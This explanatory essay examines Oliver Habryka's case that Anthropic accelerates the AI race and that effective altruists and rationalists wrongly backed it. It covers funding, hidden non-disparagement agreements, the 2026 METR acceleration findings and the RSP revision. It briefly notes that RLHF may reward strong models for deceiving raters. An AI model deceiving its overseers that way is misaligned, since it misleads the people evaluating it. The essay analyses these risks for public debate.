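# Oliver Habryka's case against Anthropic and against the support it gets from effective altruists and rationalists

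## Who is Oliver Habryka, and how closely are his communities tied to Anthropic?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, best known for LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. Since 2022 he has argued that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adds to the race to build advanced AI. He also argues that two communities he helped build were wrong to endorse the company and send it so many of their people. Anthropic's defenders, many of whom also fear AI, reply that the field is safer with careful people leading it.

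The rationalist community is the people around LessWrong and related blogs, many of whom were worried about AI before 2010. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and it supplies much of the funding and staff for AI safety. Many people belong to both, so the dispute is largely between people who know each other and agree that AI could end in catastrophe, but disagree about which work helps. Anthropic does both safety work, which is meant to make AI models controllable, honest or harmless, and capabilities work, which makes them more capable regardless of the effect on safety.

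In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka wrote that he had been running LessWrong and Lightcone for seven years, and called Lightcone the main provider of infrastructure to the rationality and AI safety communities. Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley that hosts conferences and research programmes. It also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Habryka cites Anthropic as one example of LessWrong's influence, saying that a substantial fraction of the company's leadership reads or writes on the site.

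### Anthropic and its backers

Researchers who had left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. The founders said they would put safety first. The company's theory of how it does good is a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company at the frontier raises its rivals' standards. The theory depends on Anthropic being a frontier company, one that trains the most capable models of its time, and it now plainly is.

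Some of Anthropic's first money came from donors whom EAs and rationalists knew well. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety, invested early. So did Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest funder of EA work on AI risk. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, bought $500 million of non-voting shares later, before it collapsed in November 2022. Lists of early backers often include Bankman-Fried, but Tallinn has pointed out on LessWrong that FTX took no part in the initial round.

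The effect of the early money is less clear. Tallinn thinks the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. If so, his investment made little difference. He says "aligned" investors may have helped the company recruit, but he is unsure. Wei Dai, a long-standing member of LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans. Both men treated investing as a kind of endorsement, and Habryka objects to the endorsement as much as to the money.

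The links through institutions and staff are easier to document:

- Dario Amodei was once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, an EA promise to donate a share of one's income.
- Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and formerly led Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. His marriage to Daniela Amodei is a publicly stated conflict of interest.
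- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to appoint members of Anthropic's board, had three members in 2025. One ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, another had been a managing director at the EA charity evaluator GiveWell, and the last ran an organisation that GiveWell had long funded.
- 80,000 Hours, the main EA careers adviser, has for years pointed engineers towards the company. One defender notes that the jobs it links to mostly have some connection to safety.

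Staff continued to move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic after Karnofsky. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving to help design Claude's character. He had worked full-time at the funder since the beginning of 2019.

### How much of the talent works there?

In spring 2026 Rob Bensinger, a critic of EA's record on AI, and the blogger Scott Alexander fell out on X over that record. The argument moved to LessWrong, where people disputed whether "the EAs" and "Anthropic's leadership" were one group or two. One commenter defended lumping them together by claiming that more than half of the "talent-weighted safety people in EA" were Anthropic employees. When asked for the basis, the commenter cited spreadsheets made over the years and checked with a number of other people, and gave a best guess of around 55%. Listing organisations and their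 full-time safety staff gave a figure well above 50%, which the commenter thought was an overcount.

The spreadsheets are private, so outsiders cannot check them. A reader who could would still have to accept judgements about who counts as being "in EA", which jobs are safety work, and how valuable each person's work is. "Talent-weighted" means that each person gets a weight for the value of their work, and Anthropic's share is the sum of its employees' weights divided by the sum of everyone's.

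Small changes in the weights can remove Anthropic's majority. Suppose a field has 100 people, 65 of them at Anthropic. If each of the 65 counts for two-thirds as much as a person elsewhere, Anthropic's share is 55%. If each counts for half as much, its share is 48%.

The person who had asked what the figure was based on doubted it, "especially if you're including non-technical talent". Habryka himself argued in another LessWrong exchange that technical safety research is among the less valuable kinds of work to add now, and that people who can organise, start things or communicate add much more. With those weights, Anthropic's share would probably be smaller, provided its safety staff are mostly technical.

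That other exchange also produced something closer to a public count. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted to show that METR had drawn few experienced researchers away from other safety work. For contrast, she named from memory thirty people at Anthropic who had spent years on technical safety elsewhere, including Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Evan Hubinger. She expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there might be as many again whose cases were less clear. Her list supports the claim that the concentration is large, but it can't give a percentage because it doesn't include the total number of such researchers. People can also differ widely on how much each researcher should count. In reply to Barnes, another commenter thought many of METR's people had more potential to do good than most of the thirty.

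The commenter with the spreadsheets argued that the share matters because working for a company is about the strongest common form of deference, which means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own. On this argument, if most of EA's safety talent works for Anthropic, EA's opinion of Anthropic is no longer independent. The sceptic answered that people in the San Francisco Bay Area can overlap a great deal socially and still hold very different views, and that Anthropic's leaders do differ from most EAs who work on AI safety.

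Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made that answer more specific. By his account, Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, while the people who did Open Philanthropy's AI work in 2022 generally put it higher. He added that none of the five people he had in mind still worked there. Habryka conceded part of this. He had come to think that more of the people one level below the leaders of Coefficient Giving and Anthropic hold reasonable beliefs, but that those beliefs have surprisingly little effect on what the organisations prioritise.

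Shlegeris's point seems right. Sharing staff and funders doesn't mean that EAs and Anthropic's leaders think alike, and a critic who quotes one group as evidence about the other will often be wrong. But Habryka's complaint requires only that the communities gave the company people and a good name, and the record of money and jobs is enough to establish that they did, whatever the true percentage is.

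### The argument over candour

Anthropic's leaders have described the connection as much looser. In a 2025 *Wired* article, Daniela Amodei said she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who has signed the giving pledge, said she had met effective altruists at the company but EA was not a theme of the organisation.

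A post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, called this dishonest. Its author listed many of the ties above and added that the co-founders had apparently pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The author wrote that nobody at the company needed to adopt the label, since they could just say that many people there are motivated by EA principles. The author trusted the company less to be honest when the stakes are higher because of this evasiveness about things anyone can look up.

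The replies were divided. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an EA agreed that the company should be less evasive, but thought the quotations were misleading on their own. The employee described Anthropic as far more EA-flavoured than almost any other large company, but far less so than an EA organisation. They asked for some charity towards anyone whose old statements a journalist is searching for contradictions, and pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from EA.

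Critics also raised fairness, arguing that a company that takes staff and funding from a community without acknowledging it leaves that community short of support later. One commenter countered that Anthropic gives back a lot through its safety research and the promised donations, and that its early investors had done very well. Several people thought the denials had backfired as public relations.

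Askell's remark is defensible as a description of office life. Daniela Amodei's is harder to defend because she has had close ties to the movement's institutions, though disliking a label is very different from making a false statement about safety.

According to one reply, EAs also have a conflict of interest, because they expect friendly Anthropic shareholders to fund their work. Estimates in the thread of how much sympathetic shareholders hold ranged from $5 billion to $30 billion or more. The prospect of this money could lead EA organisations to go easy on Anthropic or to favour policies that suit it. Outsiders would be entitled to discount what these organisations say, and likewise what Anthropic's critics say if they have a conflict of interest.

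### Who pays for Lightcone?

Habryka said in 2023 that most of Lightcone's money had come from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving, and that FTX's charitable fund had given a good deal in 2022. Money from Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried therefore went to both Anthropic and Lightcone. Tallinn also lent about $16.5 million for the run-down hotel that became Lighthaven.

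Open Philanthropy has since stopped funding Lightcone. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Habryka says the grantmakers still rate Lightcone as cost-effective but cannot recommend it because of political and reputational limits set by their donors. He attributes those limits to Moskovitz's wish for more strategic communication. Shlegeris regretted the loss of funding but thought Habryka's wider account of Open Philanthropy's conduct was not a good summary.

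Lightcone now depends mostly on private donors. In 2025 it spent about $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. For 2026 Habryka asked for $2 million to continue as before, and expected to shut down if he raised less than $1.4 million. A donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, at one point showed $1,457,155.

These interests give Habryka reasons both to criticize Anthropic and to hold back. He has a grievance against a funder whose main donor invested in Anthropic, so a reader may reasonably discount some of his harsher remarks about that circle. But his criticism could also cost Lightcone donations. Late in 2025 he predicted that Anthropic's employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Lightcone could use some of that money. He appears free to speak, since his LessWrong profile,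 under the name habryka, includes a statement that he has signed no agreement whose existence he must hide. He has largely parted ways with EA. On the EA Forum, Habryka, in *All of Habryka [Deactivated]'s Comments + Replies*, announced that he was closing his account, sad to see his "own actions indirectly contribute to much harm".

### His main statements, by date

- 2022: By his later account, Habryka was already doubting, before FTX collapsed, that the EA, rationalist and AI safety world was on track to solve the problems it had set itself.
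- March 2023: He gives those doubts as his reason for closing the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in that world.
- 2024: Habryka, in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, says that Anthropic had staff sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company after leaving) whose existence they had to keep secret. Anthropic replies that everyone is now free to say that they signed one.
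- Late 2025: He puts the chance that Anthropic will list its shares in 2026 at about 35%, and describes Lightcone's stance towards the AI companies as "relatively adversarial".
- Spring 2026: Answering Alexander, he argues that the 200 or more people worried about AI who went to Anthropic could instead have prepared the ground for an international halt and explained the danger to the public.

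## Does Anthropic speed up the race to build advanced AI?

Habryka set out his argument in two messages to people around Lightcone, one from October 2022 and one from January 2023, weeks before Claude went on sale. Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) made both public that March. (Ben Pace is a colleague of his at Lightcone.)

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Anthropic's plan is to do a lot of capabilities research, so that it has "a seat at the table" when AI becomes really dangerous, and then to be more careful than the others there.
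2. The plan helps only if Anthropic's leaders really are more careful.
3. Outsiders have little basis for believing that. Habryka thought he could judge their character only marginally better than that of FTX's leaders.
4. Without that trust, all Anthropic does is add "another player to an AI arms race".
5. A faster race is bad, because humanity's chances improve with more time to prepare.

He wrote that the plan "isn't inherently doomed". But he moves too quickly from doubting Anthropic's leaders to concluding that the company only adds competition. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that those leaders are more careful should still expect half the benefit they would expect if they were sure. His argument also leaves out any good that Anthropic does by changing how its rivals behave, and the company defends itself largely on those grounds.

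In the comments under the announcement, Habryka wrote that most of Anthropic's staff worked on capabilities partly to give its safety researchers state-of-the-art models to study. He thought the larger reason was the seat at the table, a goal he said "isn't crazy". Another reader asked why nobody had mentioned a simpler motive, wanting to build the most powerful AI before anyone else does.

Defenders give more weight than Habryka does to the argument that safety research needs frontier models. Studying how a model deceives its users requires a model capable of deceiving them, and results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Habryka partly answers this in his October message, where he said he found much safety research "very suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research" and suspected that people used both labels because the safety label earned them credit with EAs.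 That is a reason to look closely at each project, but it doesn't show that safety researchers could do without frontier models.

### Did training on human feedback start the boom?

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text, so it may answer a question or just write more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to fix this. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers that would be rated highly. Safety researchers, including Dario Amodei while he was at OpenAI, did much to develop the method because they wanted models that do what people ask. Such models also turned out to be much easier to sell.

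In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Habryka guessed that RLHF research had been "pushing on a commercialization bottleneck". He thought it had caused a huge rise in AI investment, and potentially an arms race between Microsoft and Google. In his October message, he also objected that RLHF makes unsafe systems look safe while they are still weak, so people take the problem less seriously. Once systems are strong, he argued, it gives them an incentive to deceive, because they get credit for whatever the raters like.

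The investment did come, but it is harder to say whether it would have come much later without safety researchers. Companies whose models were capable but hard to use had strong commercial reasons to make them useful, and simpler methods, such as training on written examples of good answers, partly achieve this. The researchers are responsible only for how much earlier RLHF arrived than it, or something as good, would have arrived without them, and nobody can reliably measure that. The early work on RLHF also came before Anthropic existed, so this claim counts against some of its founders, and the communities around them, more than against the company.

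More recent evidence gives some support to his suspicion about the two labels. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. One family of methods now serves both purposes. But much of today's reinforcement learning relies on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, so this is weak evidence about human feedback in particular.

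### How much sooner will advanced AI arrive?

The claim about RLHF is part of a larger one. Habryka wrote that the EA, rationalist and AI safety communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world with none of the three, though he was "quite uncertain" about this. He also thought the communities had had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", or how soon advanced AI arrives.

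Habryka gave his reasons in his October message. Talk of AI risk seemed to have made people keener to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), when it should have made them hesitate. People worried about the risk also seemed responsible for a very substantial fraction of the progress in AI. An alternative explanation, which he thought somewhat less likely, was that the communities attract intelligent people who are open to strange ideas and would have done well in AI anyway.

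A reader who had the impression from an earlier conversation that Habryka meant more than a decade asked how large "quite large" was. One commenter, "very angry about what happened", estimated an average speed-up of around five years across the possible outcomes. Another, apparently Habryka since the question was addressed to him, called an average of a decade "quite extreme". He put the probability of a speed-up of more than ten years at about 3%, because hardware keeps getting cheaper and someone would have tried today's methods within a decade anyway. The two estimates are compatible, since the average can be five years even if more than ten is very unlikely.

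Both estimates cover everything the communities did, not Anthropic alone, and include their disputed part in founding OpenAI and DeepMind. One commenter accepted the claim for Anthropic but was less sure about OpenAI, writing that key people talking at EA events is quite different from OpenAI not existing without EA. For DeepMind, the commenter recalled only that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had accidentally convinced one of DeepMind's founders to work on AGI. The claim is much smaller without those two companies, because OpenAI released GPT-3 before Anthropic existed.

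Estimates for Anthropic alone are much smaller. The LessWrong post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answers "at least a little", though "not actually that much". Few companies are at the frontier, so each serious competitor puts some pressure on the others to release sooner. Even a company that cares nothing about human extinction has reasons to wait, such as bugs and security holes, but it will cut more corners if it expects a rival to launch first.

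A similar argument followed Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in 2024. In *was releasing claude 3 net negative*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant doubted that OpenAI would respond by moving its safety staff to capabilities, because the skills and motives differ too much, and thought Claude 3 was not far enough ahead to force drastic changes. The possible harm would come later, because OpenAI might have put more chips and researchers into safety if its lead had been larger. Such harm is hard to detect because it consists of safety work that a rival didn't do.

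### The race to the top

Anthropic replies that a careful company at the frontier does good that it could not do elsewhere. The LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* reconstructs the beliefs behind this reply: that making very capable AI safe is probably not that hard, that totalitarian regimes or rogue actors are reasonably likely to misuse AI, and that quick experiments solve research problems better than trying to think far ahead. Someone who believes all this will think that a few months of haste do little harm and that a victory for the wrong people would do a great deal. Habryka, who thinks extra time helps a good amount, will weigh these harms differently even if he agrees on every fact about the company.

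Amodei restated the theory in an October 2026 public reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He wrote that the forces driving a race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. Under this theory, if Anthropic adopts a demanding precaution and still wins customers, rivals can no longer say that the precaution is impractical, and their staff, their customers and lawmakers can ask them to adopt it too. By the same reasoning, a company with weak models would prove nothing by taking every precaution, because nobody would think it had given anything up.

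As evidence, he listed things that had cost Anthropic money in the past year, including its support for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI companies, and its strict filters against help with biological weapons. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) picked out two others: Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months, and it turned away firms controlled from China.

Most of this list shows that Anthropic makes sacrifices, which is useful evidence about its motives. But the race-to-the-top argument requires evidence that rivals changed their behavior. SB 53 is such evidence, at least in part, because the law also binds companies that would rather ignore it. The filters count too if other companies copied them. Refusing Chinese customers has no obvious effect on how carefully OpenAI or Google works. Delaying Mythos probably relieved some of the pressure on rivals to respond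 quickly, though a company can delay a release without slowing its own research.

Four of the nine items on Calvin's own list concern speed: Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on computing to accelerate its research, and had Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his call for the industry to pace itself. They may well be ordinary for a frontier company, but that hardly answers Habryka, who objects to having another frontier company doing such things.

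In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the critic So8res (2026) accepts more of Anthropic's premise than Habryka does. So8res is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, Anthropic could be right to race and still be failing in that duty if it isn't trying hard enough to end the race.

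### A worked example

A defender of Anthropic on LessWrong used invented numbers to illustrate how someone at the company might think. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 30% if another company builds the decisive system first, and 15% if Anthropic does. Another commenter objected that Anthropic also has to build that system first, and that other companies may build dangerous systems afterwards. The defender agreed that Anthropic's net effect is not simply the difference between the two numbers.

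The sum to work out is:

*reduction in risk = (chance that Anthropic is first × risk avoided if it is) + gain from better practice at rivals − risk added by haste*

If Anthropic has a 20% chance of being first, and its being first would avoid 15 percentage points of risk, the expected benefit is 3 points. If better practice at rivals removes another point, the benefit is 4 points. But if each year of lost preparation adds 4 points of risk, and Anthropic brings the decisive system forward by six months, that adds 2 points. Anthropic then lowers the overall risk by 2 points. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

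| Change | Benefit (points) | Cost of haste (points) | Effect of Anthropic on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 points lower |
| Rivals' practice does not improve | 3 | 2 | 1 point lower |
| Anthropic has only a 5% chance of being first | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 points higher |
| Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals | 1 | 2 | 1 point higher |
| A lost year adds 10 points of risk | 4 | 5 | 1 point higher |
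| The speed-up is 18 months | 4 | 6 | 2 points higher |

With the starting numbers, Anthropic does good overall as long as it brings the decisive system forward by less than a year. If it is no more careful than its rivals, that limit falls to three months. Habryka is therefore right that trust matters a great deal, but even a distrusted company would do slightly more good than harm if it barely changed the pace and improved its rivals' conduct.

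The deepest disagreement may be over how much it matters if advanced AI arrives a year sooner. One commenter under the 2023 announcement had become much more optimistic that researchers can make AI safe by trial and error, and concluded that the communities had done far more good than Habryka thought. If trial and error works, bringing in more researchers helps a lot and moving faster does little harm, but if it doesn't, those researchers achieve little for safety and the lost time still matters.

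The sum also leaves out the loss of what Anthropic's worried employees could have done elsewhere, which Habryka stressed in his answer to Alexander. Anthropic is harder to defend when compared with a world where those people did other work than with one where they did nothing.

### What happened in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on Anthropic's speed. METR published it in November 2026, after its staff had worked inside the company for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

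Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. METR estimated that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but stressed that it was unsure.

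The press reported the finding under headlines such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The finding is awkward for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to pace itself, and it makes it harder to describe Anthropic as merely keeping up. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while Habryka's charge is about its effect on everyone else. A company can double its own pace without its rivals moving any faster. Rivals also have AI models that help with research, so they may speed up for the same reason Anthropic did, without either causing the other's acceleration.

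When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times. METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Neither explanation covers what OpenAI or Google would have done if Anthropic had not existed.

To show that Anthropic sped up its rivals, someone would need to trace particular decisions by those rivals to something Anthropic did. A rival might have brought a launch forward because of a Claude release, or moved researchers to a method that Anthropic had shown to work. A LessWrong commenter gave such an example for OpenAI, saying that many companies had experimented with training models to reason at length before answering, but that it took OpenAI's release of o1 to get them to put vast resources into it. An equally clear example involving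 Anthropic would strengthen Habryka's argument considerably.

Anthropic itself thinks its methods could speed up the race. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic knows things that would speed up its rivals and tries to keep them secret. They also make it harder for outsiders to check how fast the company is progressing.

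Kaplan's December account makes such leaks look more important. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates have typically been too high. If methods matter this much, a leaked idea or a departing researcher can help a rival quickly. Kaplan's account also supports Habryka's view that sending talented people to Anthropic affects the pace, since people find the methods. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a rival short of chips could not make full use of what it learned.

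Faster progress also doesn't necessarily mean immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. For the worked example, this means that the harm from haste would mostly come later, and that Anthropic may be slow to notice its own acceleration.

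Later that month, CA23 (2026) attacked the plan's last stage, being more careful when it matters, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. CA23 argued that Anthropic's actions reveal a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then let AI improve itself rapidly, gambling on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would secure the world against dangerous AI. CA23 called this plan deeply flawed but conceded that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has "probably" improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

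CA23's most damaging point is that a pause would be too short to allow much extra safety research, however sincere the people who ordered it. On current trends, CA23 expects Anthropic to lead by less than a month. In the worked example, most of the 15 points of avoided risk would disappear unless Anthropic's system was already much safer before the pause. This criticism holds even for readers who trust Anthropic's leaders completely, so it is in one way stronger than Habryka's. But it depends on a forecast of Anthropic's lead, which a single breakthrough could change.

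A company with a small lead could still get more time if its rivals agreed to slow down with it, and Anthropic's position at the frontier has begun to look useful for reaching such an agreement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures on the measure Pachocki suggested, which only a company at the frontier would have had, and offered to collaborate. But the two companies are still discussing which measure to use, and Kaplan thinks Pachocki's has drawbacks that a full set of limits would have to make up for.

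## Can Anthropic's leaders be trusted with the plan?

FTX collapsed in November 2022 after Sam Bankman-Fried secretly used customers' deposits to prop up his own trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In January 2023 Habryka wrote that he had only "marginally better ability to distinguish the moral character" of Anthropic's leaders from that of FTX's.

The sentence may mean that he could judge Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than he had judged FTX's, or that he could barely tell the two groups apart. Either way, he was describing a limit on his own knowledge. He did not accuse anyone at Anthropic of fraud or call fraud there likely. In the same message he was harsher about the wider community, writing that FTX was extreme in scale but close to typical in its attitude to honesty, though he said he wasn't confident about the details.

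The comparison weakens one reason to trust Amodei. Many EAs had trusted Bankman-Fried partly because he shared their ideas, knew their friends and gave to their causes. Amodei had similar credentials, and if people were wrong to rely on these once, they should rely on them less the next time. But outsiders have other evidence, including almost four more years of Anthropic's conduct. One commenter on LessWrong, who appears to work at Anthropic, also pointed out that the company is full of the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest, which makes it hard to run a conspiracy there.

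### The concealed agreements

In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which OpenAI then withdrew. That summer Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew of similar agreements at Anthropic, and that the people who had signed them were not allowed to reveal that they existed.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, then confirmed that he had signed one. After Habryka's post, he had asked the company to release him from it, and it did. He published the wording, which committed both sides to make no "disparaging or untrue remark" about each other, with exceptions for reporting crimes and for legally protected whistleblowing. Both sides also had to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Nanda received a cash payment, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise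 him. He said that he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and that he was broadly a fan of the company.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied for Anthropic that routine use of such agreements conflicted with the company's mission. He wrote that Anthropic had recently been removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so, he added, "and we regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

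Habryka called the last part "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen were not ambiguous. Nanda agreed that his own had been very explicit. The published wording shows that they are right and that McCandlish's description was misleading. Whether McCandlish lied depends on what he knew, and as a co-founder he may not have read the severance contracts. Still, the company described its conduct too favorably while correcting it.

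Such contracts matter to outsiders because former employees are among the few people who know a company well and no longer depend on it. Suppose ten people leave, and each has a 30% chance of criticising the company in public if it is badly run and a 5% chance if it is well run. Silence from all ten is then about 21 times as likely if the company is well run, so their silence is very reassuring. If five of the ten have signed agreements not to criticise the company, only the silence of the other five is evidence, and the ratio drops below 5. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreements will still rely on the larger number. Hiding the agreements therefore does more harm than the promise not to criticise, because people can allow for a promise they know about.

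### What early supporters heard about the frontier

Anthropic's critics say it promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Nobody has produced a written promise in those words, so their evidence is mostly what people remember Amodei telling them.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke with Amodei in late October 2022 and came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only "second-best models" and wait for someone else to go further. Moskovitz, an early investor, had the same impression and understood it as a commitment. Mikhail Samin, who published a long case against the company in late 2025, reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had also understood it this way.

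Anthropic's public statements from 2023 were consistent with such a policy but did not promise to keep it. The company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research, and released it only once the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said advanced the frontier, and its releases now do so routinely.

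When a LessWrong member asked several Anthropic employees about Moskovitz's belief, some said the company had never explicitly committed to this, though it might have been generally trying to do it a couple of years earlier. The member offered explanations ranging from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei deliberately misleading them, and argued that even careless wording was serious when Amodei was raising huge sums for a dangerous technology.

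Two or three people with the same memory are unlikely to have misheard independently, but they could all have heard an accurate account of the company's plans and taken it for a promise. In that case, Amodei would not have lied, but Anthropic would still be at fault for not telling them when the plans changed. Nanda, who is friendly to the company, made much the same complaint. He could imagine good reasons for its "clear shift in policies since Claude 1.0", but thought it undervalued stating them publicly.

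Habryka believed that Anthropic had broken a promise here, and repeatedly asked its staff about it. Many of them disagreed and pointed him to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which they considered a much firmer commitment. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, described the same change of strategy in March 2024, saying that Anthropic would write rules strict enough to keep it from adding to the risk of catastrophe, and would train and release models only as those rules allowed.

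### The 2026 revision of the RSP

The RSP dates from 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if the safeguards were not ready (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). In the original text, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary.

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer commits the company to pause on its own. The old requirements became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a Roadmap of safety goals that it thinks it can reach, and Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests or safeguards would be needed, so it would ask for a strong argument that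 a system is safe.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change, which he had been urging for a year. He argued that the old rules would soon have required security against state-backed hackers, and he thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. He expected that pausing alone would encourage Anthropic's rivals and make the company look alarmist.

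He also described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its third level of protections, ASL-3, in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause triggered at the start of the grey zone would come long before governments were ready to act on it.

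Karnofsky also argues that removing the automatic penalty should make it easier for staff to be honest about bad news. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have done Anthropic serious harm, so staff felt great pressure to conclude that it had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself.

Habryka accepted much of this. He called Karnofsky clear and consistent, and he had told Anthropic staff for years that the promised security was unachievable and that the company would have to change the rules. By his account, they dismissed him, and some told him to defer to the company's head of security. He objected that employees had meanwhile told him, on more than a dozen occasions, that the RSP tied Anthropic to the mast. He therefore considered the revision "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

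Karnofsky had anticipated this complaint in his post. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions, including when rivals did not adopt similar rules, but conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The 2023 proposal for such policies, which he had worked on with METR, contained an escape clause, but a company that used it was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic changed the rules before it reached that point, so it never had to make that admission. Karnofsky thought that using the clause in the current political climate would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other companies that they could drop any commitment that became inconvenient.

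Hubinger defended his own earlier statements more narrowly. He said he had been answering people who claimed the RSP did not specify when Anthropic would pause, and that it did. Habryka replied that a pause had turned out to depend on whether the leaders still thought it was a good idea, and that a company has not made a commitment if it can change it at any time.

Much of the quarrel arises because "commitment" can mean either "we won't do this" or "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". Anthropic kept the second, weaker kind of promise, but many people believed it had made the first kind, and its staff could easily have corrected them.

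Other critics go further than Habryka, or object to different things:

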